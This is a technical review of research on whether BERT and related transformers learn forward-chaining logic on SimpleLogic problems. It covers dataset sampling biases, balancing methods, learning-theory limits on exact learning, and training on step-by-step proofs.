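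The result does not carry over directly to SimpleLogic. The graphs had at most 41 points, learning became harder as they grew, and rules with several conditions are harder than single arrows. The better sampler also changed both coverage and shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues had already included equal numbers of problems at each depth, so a shortage of deep problems can't explain BERT's failure. There was still a shortage of deep proofs, because only about 9,600 (24%) of the 40,000 RP problems at depth 6 have a true query.

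Experiments on other logic problems also suggest that the way problems are sampled affects how well models generalize. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested whether models could recognize contradictions in sets of English sentences. Models trained on random problems did about 25 percentage points worse on problems with very long proofs. Training on hard problems fixed this but lowered accuracy on simpler ones. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* had also used randomly generated problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) warns that such ad hoc sampling can harm robustness much as deliberately biased sampling does.

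A model that had learned forward chaining could solve kinds of problems absent from its training data, so the trained BERT had still not learned it. Poor coverage does explain why training failed, which makes the result less paradoxical. It also weakens the more general conclusion that reasoning is hard to learn from data, since BERT might have learned more from a different sampler. However, *Beyond Statistical Learning* proves that giving every possible problem a nonzero chance of appearing in training is far from sufficient for exact learning.

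Zhang and colleagues reply that they found no evidence that adding more samplers to the training data would eventually produce a model that reasons. Their evidence for this is thin, consisting of one enriched training set (the mixture of RP and LP) and one new test (LP*).

### A procedure for short proofs, with guessing beyond

The RP-trained model scored 99.8%, 99.8%, 99.3% and 96.0% on LP problems of depths 0 to 3. A model that relied entirely on peculiarities of RP would be unlikely to do so well on LP. One possible explanation is that BERT learned to carry out two or three rounds of forward chaining and to guess when these didn't settle the query. It would then solve shallow problems from any sampler. On deeper problems, it would guess well under RP, where it had learned which problems tend to have true answers, and much worse under LP. The scores roughly fit this explanation, as does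 the gradual decline of the mixture-trained model on LP*.

The LP-trained model does not fit this account. It scored 53.0% on RP at depth 2, so it could not carry out two rounds on every problem. At best, it had learned a method that works for the proofs LP produces.

In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues concede that BERT seems to generalize well at depths below 3, but object that its accuracy never reaches 100%, even in-distribution. They would expect this of a model that relies on statistical features, which almost never determine the answer completely. The argument isn't convincing, because their own table lists 100.0% accuracy for the LP-trained model on LP at depths 0 and 1, at least after rounding. The small shortfalls elsewhere could also come from the network carrying out a correct procedure for short proofs imprecisely. The conference version omits the argument. Better evidence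 that BERT uses statistical features comes from RP-balance, a version of RP in which the number of rules no longer predicts the answer for problems with up to 80 rules.

### Passing a second test

Failure on a second sampler shows that a model hasn't learned the rules, but success is much weaker evidence that it has. The mixture-trained BERT scored almost perfectly on both RP and LP, which might have suggested that it could reason, but testing it on LP* showed that it could not. A model that passed LP* could still fail on the next variant. Because a sampler can put all its probability on a single problem, a model would have to answer all 10^360 problems correctly to score perfectly under every possible sampler.

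The same limit applies to much stronger models. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* reports that GPT-5 scored 100% on two sets of 3,600 SimpleLogic-type problems each, with depths up to 11, one in ordinary words and one in random characters. Zero errors in 3,600 problems is good evidence that GPT-5's error rate on each kind of problem is below 0.1%, but only for problems from the same generator.

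## Removing a statistical clue from the training data

In RP data, the number of rules alone often allows a good guess at the answer. When a problem has more than 40 rules, the query is more likely to be true than false, and at 80 rules 92.7% of queries are true. Zhang and colleagues call such a property a statistical feature, because it correlates with the answer without determining it. They created RP-balance by removing this feature from most of the RP data, to test whether BERT relied on it.

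### Why more rules mean more true answers

Inference with definite clauses is monotonic, meaning that adding facts or rules never removes a conclusion. Suppose we add the rule "if C and D, then E" to the running example. Forward chaining still proves A, B, C and D, but now it also proves E and F, so the query F changes from false to true.

Before any selection by depth, the share of true answers in RP can't fall as the number of rules grows, if the number of predicates and facts stays the same. RP could produce a problem with 81 rules by drawing 80 and then one more at random. The extra rule leaves every true query true and turns some false ones true. The same argument works for extra facts and for uniform sampling.

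Zhang and colleagues found that the share of true answers rises with the number of rules in RP, LP and uniform samples, though at a different rate in each. They concluded that statistical features are inherent in logical reasoning and will appear in any dataset that is "not adversarially constructed". In his 2023 talk, Van den Broeck went further and said one cannot make the data "clean".

Monotonicity doesn't explain the trend in LP, however. According to the printed algorithm, LP discards any rule that contradicts its labels. An extra rule therefore never changes an answer, and a query should be just as likely to be true with 100 rules as with 10. The trend probably comes from a later step, in which the researchers selected equal numbers of problems at each depth. This can easily keep more true queries among long problems and more false ones among short problems. *Competency Problems* (2021)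 analyses this side effect for language datasets. If a sampler rejects examples in a biased way, a previously unrelated feature can come to predict the answer. Drawing more examples from the same sampler doesn't help, but using a different sampler might.

A less obvious statistical feature is the branching factor, the average number of predicates per rule, with each fact counted as a rule of length 1:

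branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length is its number of conditions plus one for the conclusion. The running example has three rules, with lengths 3, 2 and 2, so its branching factor is (2 + 7) / (2 + 3) = 1.8. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, and Zhang and colleagues found that true answers become rarer in RP as the branching factor rises.

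The rules of logic don't determine the direction of this trend. Adding "if C and D, then E" raises the example's branching factor to (2 + 10) / (2 + 4) = 2.0 but makes F true. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* reports correlations for RP and LP data whose depths the researchers balanced differently. In that data, on a scale from −1 to 1, the branching factor correlates slightly positively with true answers in RP (0.082). The number of facts correlates positively with true answers in RP (0.123) but negatively in LP (−0.171), so a model that had learned from RP to expect "true" when there are many facts would be misled on LP.

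### Making RP-balance

Balancing a dataset by dropping problems until half the queries are true at each number of rules would give a model little practice on problems with many rules. At 38 rules, the answers are already nearly even, so 6,822 of 6,860 problems would remain. At 80 rules, only about 170 of the 2,322 problems have a false query, and keeping those and an equal number of true ones would leave 339. The balanced dataset would contain 20 problems with 38 rules for every one with 80, compared with three in RP.

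Zhang and colleagues therefore also required that balancing change neither the size of the dataset nor the share of problems with each number of rules. To achieve this, they had to draw many more problems than they would keep. Suppose that a share *p* of the *n* problems with a certain number of rules have a true query. The rarer answer makes up min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of them, so dropping the surplus leaves 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) × *n* problems. To end up with *n*, one has to draw *k* times as many at the start:

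*k* = 1 / (2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*))

When the answers are evenly split, *k* is 1. At 80 rules, *p* is 0.927 and *k* is about 6.8. The researchers drew 5.6 million problems, ten times the size of the dataset, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They estimated that balancing problems with up to 110 rules would require drawing more than 100 times the size of the dataset and take about 200 hours. By the formula, a factor of 100 means that 99.5% of the queries at some number of rules have the same answer. They stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of RP problems. In the other 10%, the number of rules still predicts the answer.

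### What BERT scored on balanced data

The table gives accuracy in percent at depth 6 for the original experiment and for the replication by Enström and colleagues.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| RP | RP-balance | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| RP | LP | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| RP-balance | RP | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| RP-balance | RP-balance | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| RP-balance | LP | 68.1 | 57.2 |

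The model trained on RP scored 95.5% on RP but 88.3% on RP-balance. Reliance on the number of rules is not the only possible explanation for this drop, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it is, since every problem in RP-balance comes from the same sampler as RP. RP-balance is evidently a little harder in itself, which may account for 2.6 of the 7.2 points. The model trained on RP-balance also did worse on it (94.4%) than on RP (97.0%), even though the number of rules didn't help predict the answers in its training data for problems with up to 80 rules. A model that relied on something closely tied to the number of rules, such as the length of the text, would also have lost accuracy.

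Changing the training data gives better evidence. BERT scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6 after training on RP-balance, up from 57.3% after training on RP, with the same network and the same number of training problems. At depth 5 the score rose from 75.0% to 81.3%, and at depths up to 3 there was little room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues report in the conference version of their study that T5 also generalized better after training on RP-balance. The replication also found a gain for BERT, of 7.2 points at depth 6. But the RP-trained model's score on LP differs by 7.3 points between the original and the replication, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain, although both experiments found an improvement.

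Balancing also changed the mix of training problems. RP-balance contains almost seven times as many false queries with 80 rules as RP does. Some of the improvement on LP may therefore come from training on long problems with many unproved predicates, which are common in LP but rare in RP, rather than from removing a shortcut. This could also explain why the model trained on RP-balance scored higher than the RP-trained model on RP itself. Either way, the number of rules, or something closely tied to it, influenced what BERT learned.

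The statistical clue doesn't account for most of the failure on LP. At depth 6, the RP-trained model scored 38.2 points lower on LP than on problems from its own sampler. For the model trained on RP-balance, the gap was 26.3 points. Balancing closed less than a third of the gap, and only about a fifth in the replication.

Other statistical features may explain part of the rest. One comes from balancing false queries by a depth measured backwards from the query. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* points out that forward chaining usually runs out of new conclusions after a few rounds in false RP problems selected this way. A true query of depth 6 needs six rounds, so a long run of inferences is a sign that the answer is "true". RP-balance doesn't remove this clue. Balancing also wouldn't stop BERT from guessing on deep problems if it had learned only a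 few rounds of inference.

### The cost of removing several features at once

Zhang and colleagues argue that removing several statistical features together is computationally infeasible. A combination of features predicts the answer better than any one of them, so the rarer answer becomes rarer still and *k* grows. They give an example from RP:

| Problems to balance | Share with a true query (*p*) | *k* |
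|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 0.908 | about 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 0.975 | 20 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 0.991 | about 56 |

Each added feature roughly triples the number of problems to draw, which the researchers describe as roughly exponential growth. They note that other combinations are even more lopsided. For some, *k* is infinite. For example, if a problem has five predicates and five facts, every possible query is a fact and the answer is always "true". No sampler can balance such problems, but none needs to, because the counts determine the answer.

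The method needs so many extra problems partly because Zhang and colleagues oversampled the whole dataset at the rate that its most lopsided part required. But before it draws any content, a sampler like RP can fix the numbers of facts, rules and conditions per rule, which together determine the branching factor. It could therefore draw extra problems only for the combinations that need them, and almost none at 38 rules. The total number of problems drawn would depend on the average *k* rather than the largest.

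Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing too few features leaves shortcuts in the data, while balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. Their example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the output alone, but the pair determines it, so a model could not learn the function from a dataset that was balanced for pairs as well. In SimpleLogic, the facts, rules and query together determine the answer. The features worth removing are those that are easier to compute than a proof and sometimes wrong. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a model could still learn the task from a dataset with no shortcuts.

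### Choosing the query last

Rejection sampling draws problems at random and discards the unwanted ones, which takes a lot of computation because it must keep drawing until the rarer answer turns up. But forward chaining finds the truth value of every predicate in a problem, so a sampler can compute these values first and then choose the query based on which answers are available.

*Beyond Statistical Learning* and *To See the Unseen* both describe data made in this way. The researchers drew facts and rules much as RP does, ran forward chaining, and then picked a true predicate as the query with probability 0.5 and a false one otherwise. In the running example, a true query would be A, B, C or D, and a false one would be E or F. The problem has three rules, two facts and a branching factor of 1.8 in either case, so these numbers give no clue to the answer.

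The same goes for any other property of the facts and rules alone, in any combination, including all three features in the infeasibility argument. Removing them takes only a coin toss per problem, as long as the sampler discards problems in which every predicate has the same truth value. Both papers present the coin toss as a way to balance the answers and don't describe it as a way to remove shortcuts.

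*RobustLR* describes a related method explicitly intended to reduce statistical features. Because its problems include negation, the sampler can control exactly how many answers are true and how many are false within each set of facts and rules. For a third answer, "unknown", the researchers still had to generate extra examples and discard some.

Features that involve the query itself remain even when the query is chosen last. A query is more likely to be provable if ten rules conclude it than if only one does. Of the ten features measured in the RP data of *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, the number of rules that conclude the query correlates most strongly with the answer, at 0.486. Selecting equal numbers of problems at each depth afterwards could also bring back the features that the coin toss had removed.

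### Building problems in pairs

Features of the query can also be balanced by pairing each problem with a near-copy that has the opposite answer. If both problems have the same number of rules, of facts, and of rules that conclude the query, every combination of these features occurs equally often with each answer. Each pair needs only two problems however many features are matched, so the exponential growth disappears.

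In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built such pairs for satisfiability four years before SimpleLogic. They added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then made it satisfiable again by negating one variable occurrence in the last clause. The two formulas differed in about one place in a thousand. They did this because a network could otherwise have predicted the answer from "crude statistics".

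Their network, NeuroSAT, classified 85% of new problems correctly. For 70% of the satisfiable ones, they could read a satisfying assignment from its internal values, so it had learned to find solutions rather than just guess from surface properties. But NeuroSAT isn't a transformer. It works on a graph of the formula and is designed so that the order of clauses and variables doesn't matter. An LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, didn't get above 50% even on its training problems.

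*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs with transformers that write out their steps. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) used them to test language models. Even a single edit can introduce a small clue, because some of the 2026 paper's edits delete a clause and leave the satisfiable formula one clause shorter.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* applies the idea to problems like those in SimpleLogic. To make a false RP query true, the researchers added a rule that completed a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion. To make a true query false, they removed rules or facts until the proof failed, and usually added replacements that didn't restore it. The table shows how far the correlations with a true answer fell once the dataset included the edited copies.

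| Feature | RP before | RP after | LP before | LP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
| Number of facts | 0.123 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |
| Number of rules concluding the query | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |

Making edited copies of 700,000 problems for each of 15 passes through the data took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores. RP-balance had taken 20 hours on 40 cores, for a smaller dataset and a single feature. Approximate joint removal is therefore computationally feasible, but it is far from complete in RP, where the number of rules concluding the query still has a correlation of 0.131 with the answer. A correlation near zero can also hide a shortcut, because more rules still go with true answers among the original problems and with false answers among the copies. The researchers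 acknowledge that a model could exploit both patterns if it learned to tell originals from copies.

The researchers trained eight-layer decoders on RP, with and without the edited copies, and tested how well the models answered LP problems directly. Among models that had also learned to write out inference steps, the copies raised LP accuracy by an average of 7.1 points. To check that this wasn't just an effect of more data, the researchers compared training sets of equal size. The copies still raised LP accuracy, from 76.9% to 85.1%, though the gain varied widely over the three runs.

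On average, models trained only to answer directly gained nothing on LP and lost 27.5 points of accuracy on RP. The simplest model dropped from 87.9% to 55.7% on RP, close to guessing. The researchers suggest that a model that had depended entirely on statistical features has nothing left to learn from once those features are removed. Most of these models did not learn forward chaining, even though the edited data made the shortcuts much less useful.

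## Why high average accuracy does not fix the rule that was learned

Even when a dataset has no statistical clues, several rules can fit every example. *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a Google DeepMind paper, analyzes this problem using learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples. Training minimizes average error, but a wrong rule can still have a tiny average error.

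### Average loss and worst-case loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad an answer is. The simplest kind, 0/1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a model *f*, a correct rule *f*\* and a sampler that draws inputs *x*, there are two ways to turn it into a score for the whole model:

average loss = probability that *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*) when the sampler draws *x*

worst-case loss = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*\*(*x*) for at least one valid *x*, otherwise 0

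The average loss is the error rate on examples drawn from one sampler, so 99% in-distribution accuracy means an average loss of 0.01. Exact learning, which the DeepMind researchers take from Dana Angluin's 1988 work, requires a worst-case loss of 0.

A model has zero worst-case loss if and only if it succeeds under every sampler, because a model that gets even one input wrong fails under a sampler that always draws that input.

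Average loss is much easier to control. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature of an example by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With *d* features and *n* training examples, a linear classifier that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most about (*d* log *n*)/*n*, up to a constant factor, whichever sampler draws the training and test data. Rare examples don't weaken this guarantee, because they are just as rare in the test as in training. For the same reason, the guarantee puts almost no limit on the classifier's error rate on those rare examples.

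### Two rules that no example separates

Suppose the inputs are strings of *d* bits and there are only two candidate rules. One always answers 0, and the other answers 1 only for the all-zeros string. A uniform sampler has full support because it gives every string the same probability, but the training data fit both rules until the all-zeros string appears. With 100 bits, that takes about 10^30 examples on average. Proposition 3.1 of *Beyond Statistical Learning* states that with far fewer than 2^*d* examples, any learner has a substantial chance of failing on one of the two rules.

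Theorem 3.2 generalizes this to any sampler and any pair of rules. Let *p* be the probability that the sampler draws an input on which the two rules disagree. If the learner gets fewer than 1/(2*p*) examples, then for at least one of the rules it fails to return that rule with probability at least 1/4. The proof is short:

1. The probability that all *n* examples miss the region of disagreement is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is at least 1 − *np*.
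2. When they all miss it, the training data are the same under both rules. The learner returns the same function either way, and that function can match only one of them.
3. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 − *np*. With *n* below 1/(2*p*), the sum is more than 1/2, so at least one of them is above 1/4.

The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so the limit still applies to a bigger network or longer training. With more than two candidate rules, the pair that disagrees least often determines the limit. The researchers note that an elementary upper bound matches this limit up to a factor of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

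### Comparing two numbers

In the all-zeros example, the learner sees only one kind of answer for a very long time. The DeepMind researchers therefore give another example, in which both answers are about equally common. The input is two *m*-bit numbers, LEFT and RIGHT. One rule outputs 1 if LEFT is greater than RIGHT, and the other if LEFT is greater than or equal to RIGHT. A linear classifier can compute either rule by weighting each bit by its place value (4, 2 and 1 for three bits), with a minus sign for the bits of RIGHT.

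The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. Under uniform sampling, this happens with probability 2^−*m*, because each of the *m* bits of RIGHT must match the corresponding bit of LEFT.

| Bits per number | Probability of a tie | Accuracy of the wrong rule | Examples below which the theorem applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 96.9% | 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 99.90% | 512 |
| 20 | 1 in about 1 million | 99.9999% | 524,288 |
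| 32 | 1 in about 4.3 billion | 99.99999998% | about 2.1 billion |

With 10-bit numbers, any learner given fewer than 512 random examples fails on one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. A sample of 511 examples has a 61% chance of containing no ties, and it takes 3,067 examples to bring that chance below 5%. The more accurate the wrong rule is, the more examples it takes to rule it out. A single tie would be enough to choose between the two rules, so the task is hard because ties are rare in random samples rather than because the computation is difficult.

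The DeepMind researchers say that a learner has picked up a statistical shortcut when its worst-case loss is large compared with the best possible. They point out that shortcuts in this sense are unavoidable on some problems, whichever learner is used.

For SimpleLogic, the theorem explains some possible errors better than others. A program that runs forward chaining for only five rounds and then answers "false" to everything still unproved is wrong only about true queries of depth 6, which make up about 3.4% of the RP data. The theorem's threshold for distinguishing this program from the correct rule is about 15 examples, and the RP training set of 280,000 problems contained about 9,600 that contradict the program. A lack of separating examples therefore can't explain why BERT made mistakes on deep RP problems. It could explain mistakes on problems that RP hardly ever generates, such as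 those with 120 rules and half the predicates unproved, because a rule that was wrong only on these could fit the entire training set.

### The price of having no preferences

Theorem 3.2 does not specify which of the two rules a learner fails on. A program that always returned "greater than or equal" would need no examples if that were the right rule. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this weakness and prove a version of the theorem for symmetric learners that applies to one specific rule.

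A learner is symmetric under a transformation if transforming its training data changes the function it learns in the same way. A transformer trained from scratch on a true-or-false task has label symmetry, as long as its random starting parameters favour neither answer. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the training data would swap its predictions too. It also has token symmetry, because no token is special before training. Swapping two tokens throughout the data would swap their roles in the learned function.

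These two symmetries are enough to make the comparison task hard. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the inputs reverses the order of the numbers, so with three bits, 7 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1. The rule "LEFT is greater than or equal to RIGHT" becomes "LEFT is less than or equal to RIGHT". Swapping the answers as well gives "LEFT is greater than RIGHT", which is the rival rule. A learner with both symmetries therefore fails equally often on the two rules. With fewer than 512 examples, the two failure probabilities add up to more than 1/2, so the learner fails on each 10-bit rule with probability at least 1/4.

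In the general result, Theorem 3.3, the sampler must have the same symmetries as the learner, and *p* becomes the smallest probability that the target rule disagrees with a transformed version that differs from it. A general-purpose learner starts without preferences and must acquire them from data. The researchers regard the theorem as a precise form of an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made against neural networks in 1988, although it applies to any symmetric learner.

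The same two symmetries yield no useful bound for SimpleLogic. Renaming the adjectives doesn't change what forward chaining computes, so it creates no rival rule. Swapping the answers creates a rival that is wrong on every problem, so one example rules it out. The theorem shows that some simple rules are hard for a transformer to learn exactly, but not that forward chaining is one of them.

### How training can undo a correct solution

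Neural networks normally train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They don't train on 0/1 loss because small changes to the parameters usually leave it unchanged, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust them. Cross-entropy loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer but never reaches 0, so training keeps changing the parameters even when every answer is already right.

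A three-bit version of the comparison task shows how this can damage a correct rule. Suppose a linear classifier answers "greater" whenever its score is above 0, and starts with the correct weights: 4, 2 and 1 for LEFT, and −4, −2 and −1 for RIGHT. The training data contain only two examples, 7 against 0 ("greater") and 0 against 7 ("not greater"). All three bits of 7 are 1, so each step of gradient descent raises all three LEFT weights and lowers all three RIGHT weights by the same amount. The threshold stays at 0 because the two examples' effects on it cancel.

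| Change in each weight | LEFT weights | RIGHT weights | Score for 7 against 0 | Score for 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 2, 1 | −4, −2, −1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | −5, −3, −2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 3 | −6, −4, −3 | 13 | −1 |

The classifier grows more confident about both training examples while it loses the ability to compare 4 (100 in binary) with 3 (011), because its weights are slowly drifting towards a rule that only counts ones. At a learning rate of 1, the first shift takes about 7,000 steps and the second another 140,000.

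The DeepMind researchers explain this behaviour with a general result. When a linear classifier can fit all its training examples, gradient descent on cross-entropy eventually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Unless the dataset is very large or carefully chosen, this classifier often differs from the exact rule. In their simulations of the "greater than" task, the number of examples needed for the two to match grew exponentially with *m*.

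Something similar reportedly happens in transformers. In *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Van den Broeck (2024) reports that when training starts from "the perfect parameters" for the reasoning algorithm, gradient descent "will un-learn" it. The slide gives no accuracy figures and includes the comment "we don't understand what is going on". *Beyond Statistical Learning* credits the demonstration to Van den Broeck's 2023 talk and suggests that cross-entropy is the cause. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on the analogy with linear classifiers, and the DeepMind researchers did not test it on a transformer.

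If this explanation is right, better initial weights would not be enough to make BERT learn forward chaining. Even a network that started with the hand-built BERT's weights would need training data or a loss that kept it from moving away from that solution.

### Choosing examples to teach the rule

The three-bit classifier would have stayed correct on 4 against 3 if that pair had been among its training examples. As the score for the pair fell, the loss on it would have risen, and training would have adjusted the weights to correct it. Well-chosen examples can therefore prevent errors that a much larger random sample may not.

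A teaching set is a set of examples chosen so that a particular learner ends up with a particular rule. The DeepMind researchers prove that for any linear rule on *d* bits, at most 2*d* + 2 examples are enough to teach it to a maximum-margin classifier. Two 10-bit numbers have 20 bits in total, so 42 examples are enough, out of more than a million possible inputs.

Such a set depends on the learner as well as the rule. The researchers expect a multilayer network trained on the same 42 examples to do very poorly. More flexible learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible. Even with a good set, gradient descent can be slow to reach the exact rule, as it was in their simulations with linear classifiers.

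In Angluin's original setting, the learner can make a membership query, which requests the correct answer to one chosen input, or an equivalence query, which proposes a complete rule and requests a counterexample. One membership query about a tie would settle the choice between "greater than" and "greater than or equal". For SimpleLogic, forward chaining can answer any membership query in linear time. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer, because someone would have to find a problem that the trained network gets wrong or show that it gets all 10^360 problems right.

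Selsam and colleagues built paired problems for NeuroSAT that resemble a teaching set, because each pair shows the learner a small change that reverses the answer. But more than one rule could still fit all the pairs.

### What a test without errors certifies

Suppose a model makes no errors on *n* random test problems. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability equals 0.05 when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher error rate, an error-free test would have less than a 5% chance, so we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*.

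The DeepMind researchers tested their own SimpleLogic models on 2,048 problems. A model that makes no errors on a test of that size could still have an error rate of up to about 0.15%, and a single error would raise that bound to about 0.23%. Halving the bound takes twice as many problems, and it reaches zero only when every possible problem has been tested.

In the comparison task, a model can learn the wrong rule and still pass every random test. A model that had learned "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal" for 10-bit numbers would have a 13.5% chance of passing 2,048 random tests without an error. With 32-bit numbers, it would almost certainly pass them all. Checking every pair is feasible for 10-bit numbers, which have about a million pairs, but not for 32-bit numbers, which have 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

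The bound also applies only to problems drawn by the same sampler as the test problems. A model that makes no errors on 2,048 RP problems could still get many LP problems wrong.

### Whether exactness is worth pursuing

One objection is that ordinary training keeps working better. Developers test a model, find its weak spots, add data and train again. *Beyond Statistical Learning* concedes that this process might eventually arrive at a teaching set, or at least remove errors until models are logically coherent for practical purposes. Its examples of failure, such as GPT-4's 0.6% success rate on travel planning, also come from models that newer ones have surpassed. The paper grants that newer models often fix reported problems, but doubts that the underlying weakness has gone, because people kept finding new failures of the same kind.

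Their better argument is that even rare errors can matter. An error rate of 0.15% may be negligible for a single question, but if a task requires 1,000 inferences in a row, each with an independent 0.15% chance of error, all of them will be right only about 22% of the time. Even a very small error rate may also be too high if one mistake could be catastrophic. How much exactness matters therefore depends on the use, and a low error rate on realistic problems is enough for many uses.

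Another objection is that nobody could tell whether a large network had become exact. The DeepMind researchers agree that verification is very hard, especially in natural language, where the same statement can be phrased in many ways. They reply that a goal can guide the design of learning methods even when nobody can confirm that a model has reached it. They also suggest adversarial tests, in which an algorithm searches for inputs that make the model fail, and formal proofs about the network.

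An ordinary program could also handle the logic. This works completely for SimpleLogic, since a short parser can read the templates and forward chaining can then derive the answer. With less regular text, a learned model must first translate the problem into formal language, and its errors carry over to the answer. One translator from 2025 was reportedly correct 76% of the time on familiar kinds of problems and 46% on others.

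### Exact rules from trained networks

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) showed in *Differentiable Exact Learning* that gradient training can produce rules that are provably correct on every input. Their tasks were arithmetic and simulating simple computers, and their networks were not transformers.

Their learner is a small network that controls a pointer on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step the network reads the symbol under the pointer, writes a symbol in its place and moves the pointer by one cell or stops. (The simulation task also allows jumps between marked places.) The network's memory is a vector *h*, and the main model updates it with one matrix for each possible symbol *x*:

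new *h* = *A*[*x*] · old *h*

Two more matrices for each symbol turn the old *h* into scores for what to write and where to move, and the network takes the highest-scoring option. Because the grid holds the data and the intermediate results, the network only has to store which part of the procedure it is in.

The training data record what a hand-written expert program read, wrote and did at each step, but not its internal state. The researchers chose this format because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even with unlimited examples. Records of the program's actions avoid this limit in principle.

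| Task | Training records | Longest training input | Longest input tested successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Simulating simple computers | 75 | 5 symbols | 500 symbols |

The last column shows where the researchers stopped testing, and the best networks had not failed by that point. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes more than 50 million steps, and successful networks got every step right. The simulator, a network with 4,335 parameters, was trained on records of five programs and also ran five others that were not in its training data. Some training runs did worse, and a variant designed to be easier to interpret failed to fit even small training sets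 for decimal arithmetic.

The training data did not determine this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed wrong controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert at every step on all inputs up to the training length but stop too early on some longer ones, so no amount of data at those lengths could rule them out. The larger networks of the interpretable variant were large enough to represent these wrong controllers, yet in each task five of the six configurations succeeded up to the limit of the tests. By the reasoning behind Theorem 3.2, a learner that always picks the right rule here would fail if the wrong controller were the target, but this failure is harmless because nobody wants to learn that controller. Gradient descent evidently favoured the rule that generalizes, though the researchers leave open why and how reliably it does so.

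Longer tests also could not have settled whether the networks were exact. The researchers prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a length such that, if the controllers agree on all inputs up to that length, they agree on every input. Instead, they extracted an explicit controller from each trained network. One method records the vectors *h* that arise while the network runs, groups nearby vectors into one state, and makes the groups finer until each pair of state and symbol leads to exactly one next state. This produces a small table of states and actions that people can read and reason about.

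GPT-6 Astra then wrote eight proofs that such extracted controllers match the expert on every valid input of any length, and the researchers checked them. The proofs cover binary and decimal arithmetic and the simulation of every computer of the type studied. Each proof relates the states of the extracted controller to stages of the expert program and shows that every step preserves this correspondence. Programs checked the finite list of transitions.

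The guarantee for the trained networks themselves is weaker because it holds only if their internal vectors stay close enough to the extracted states in every possible run. The researchers tested this condition on samples but did not prove it.

These controllers also had much more to learn from than the BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained. They were trained on each action of a correct procedure, while BERT was trained only on problems and their final answers. Even for binary multiplication, the controllers had to infer only 32 internal states of the expert.

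## Training models to write out the inference steps

Forward chaining produces every intermediate conclusion in a SimpleLogic problem, so these conclusions can also be used as worked steps for training. Enström and colleagues added such steps to the RP, LP and RP-balance datasets and trained two models on them. Both models start from BART, a pretrained transformer that generates text and is about as large as BERT.

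WP-BART ("whole proof") writes a complete proof followed by TRUE or FALSE. SIP-BART ("symbolic iterative proof") writes one rule at a time. If the rule's conditions are met, an ordinary program adds its conclusion to the facts. Otherwise, the program leaves the facts unchanged. In both cases it then runs the network again, until the network writes True or False or the limit of 100 rounds is reached.

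For the query D in the running example, the three kinds of training look like this.

| Model | Facts in the input | Text to produce |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | A, B | true |
| WP-BART | A, B | the whole proof of D, then TRUE |
| SIP-BART, round 1 | A, B | if A and B, then C |
| SIP-BART, round 2 | A, B, C | if C, then D |
| SIP-BART, round 3 | A, B, C, D | True |

SIP-BART gets three training examples from this one problem. In total, the researchers turned 840,000 problems into 3,986,165 single steps.

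### Answers, whole proofs and single steps

The table shows average accuracy in percent over all depths. The figures for BERT come from the replication by the same researchers.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | WP-BART | SIP-BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | LP | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| LP | RP | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |
| LP | RP-balance | 72.7 | 81.4 | 99.81 |
| RP | RP | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
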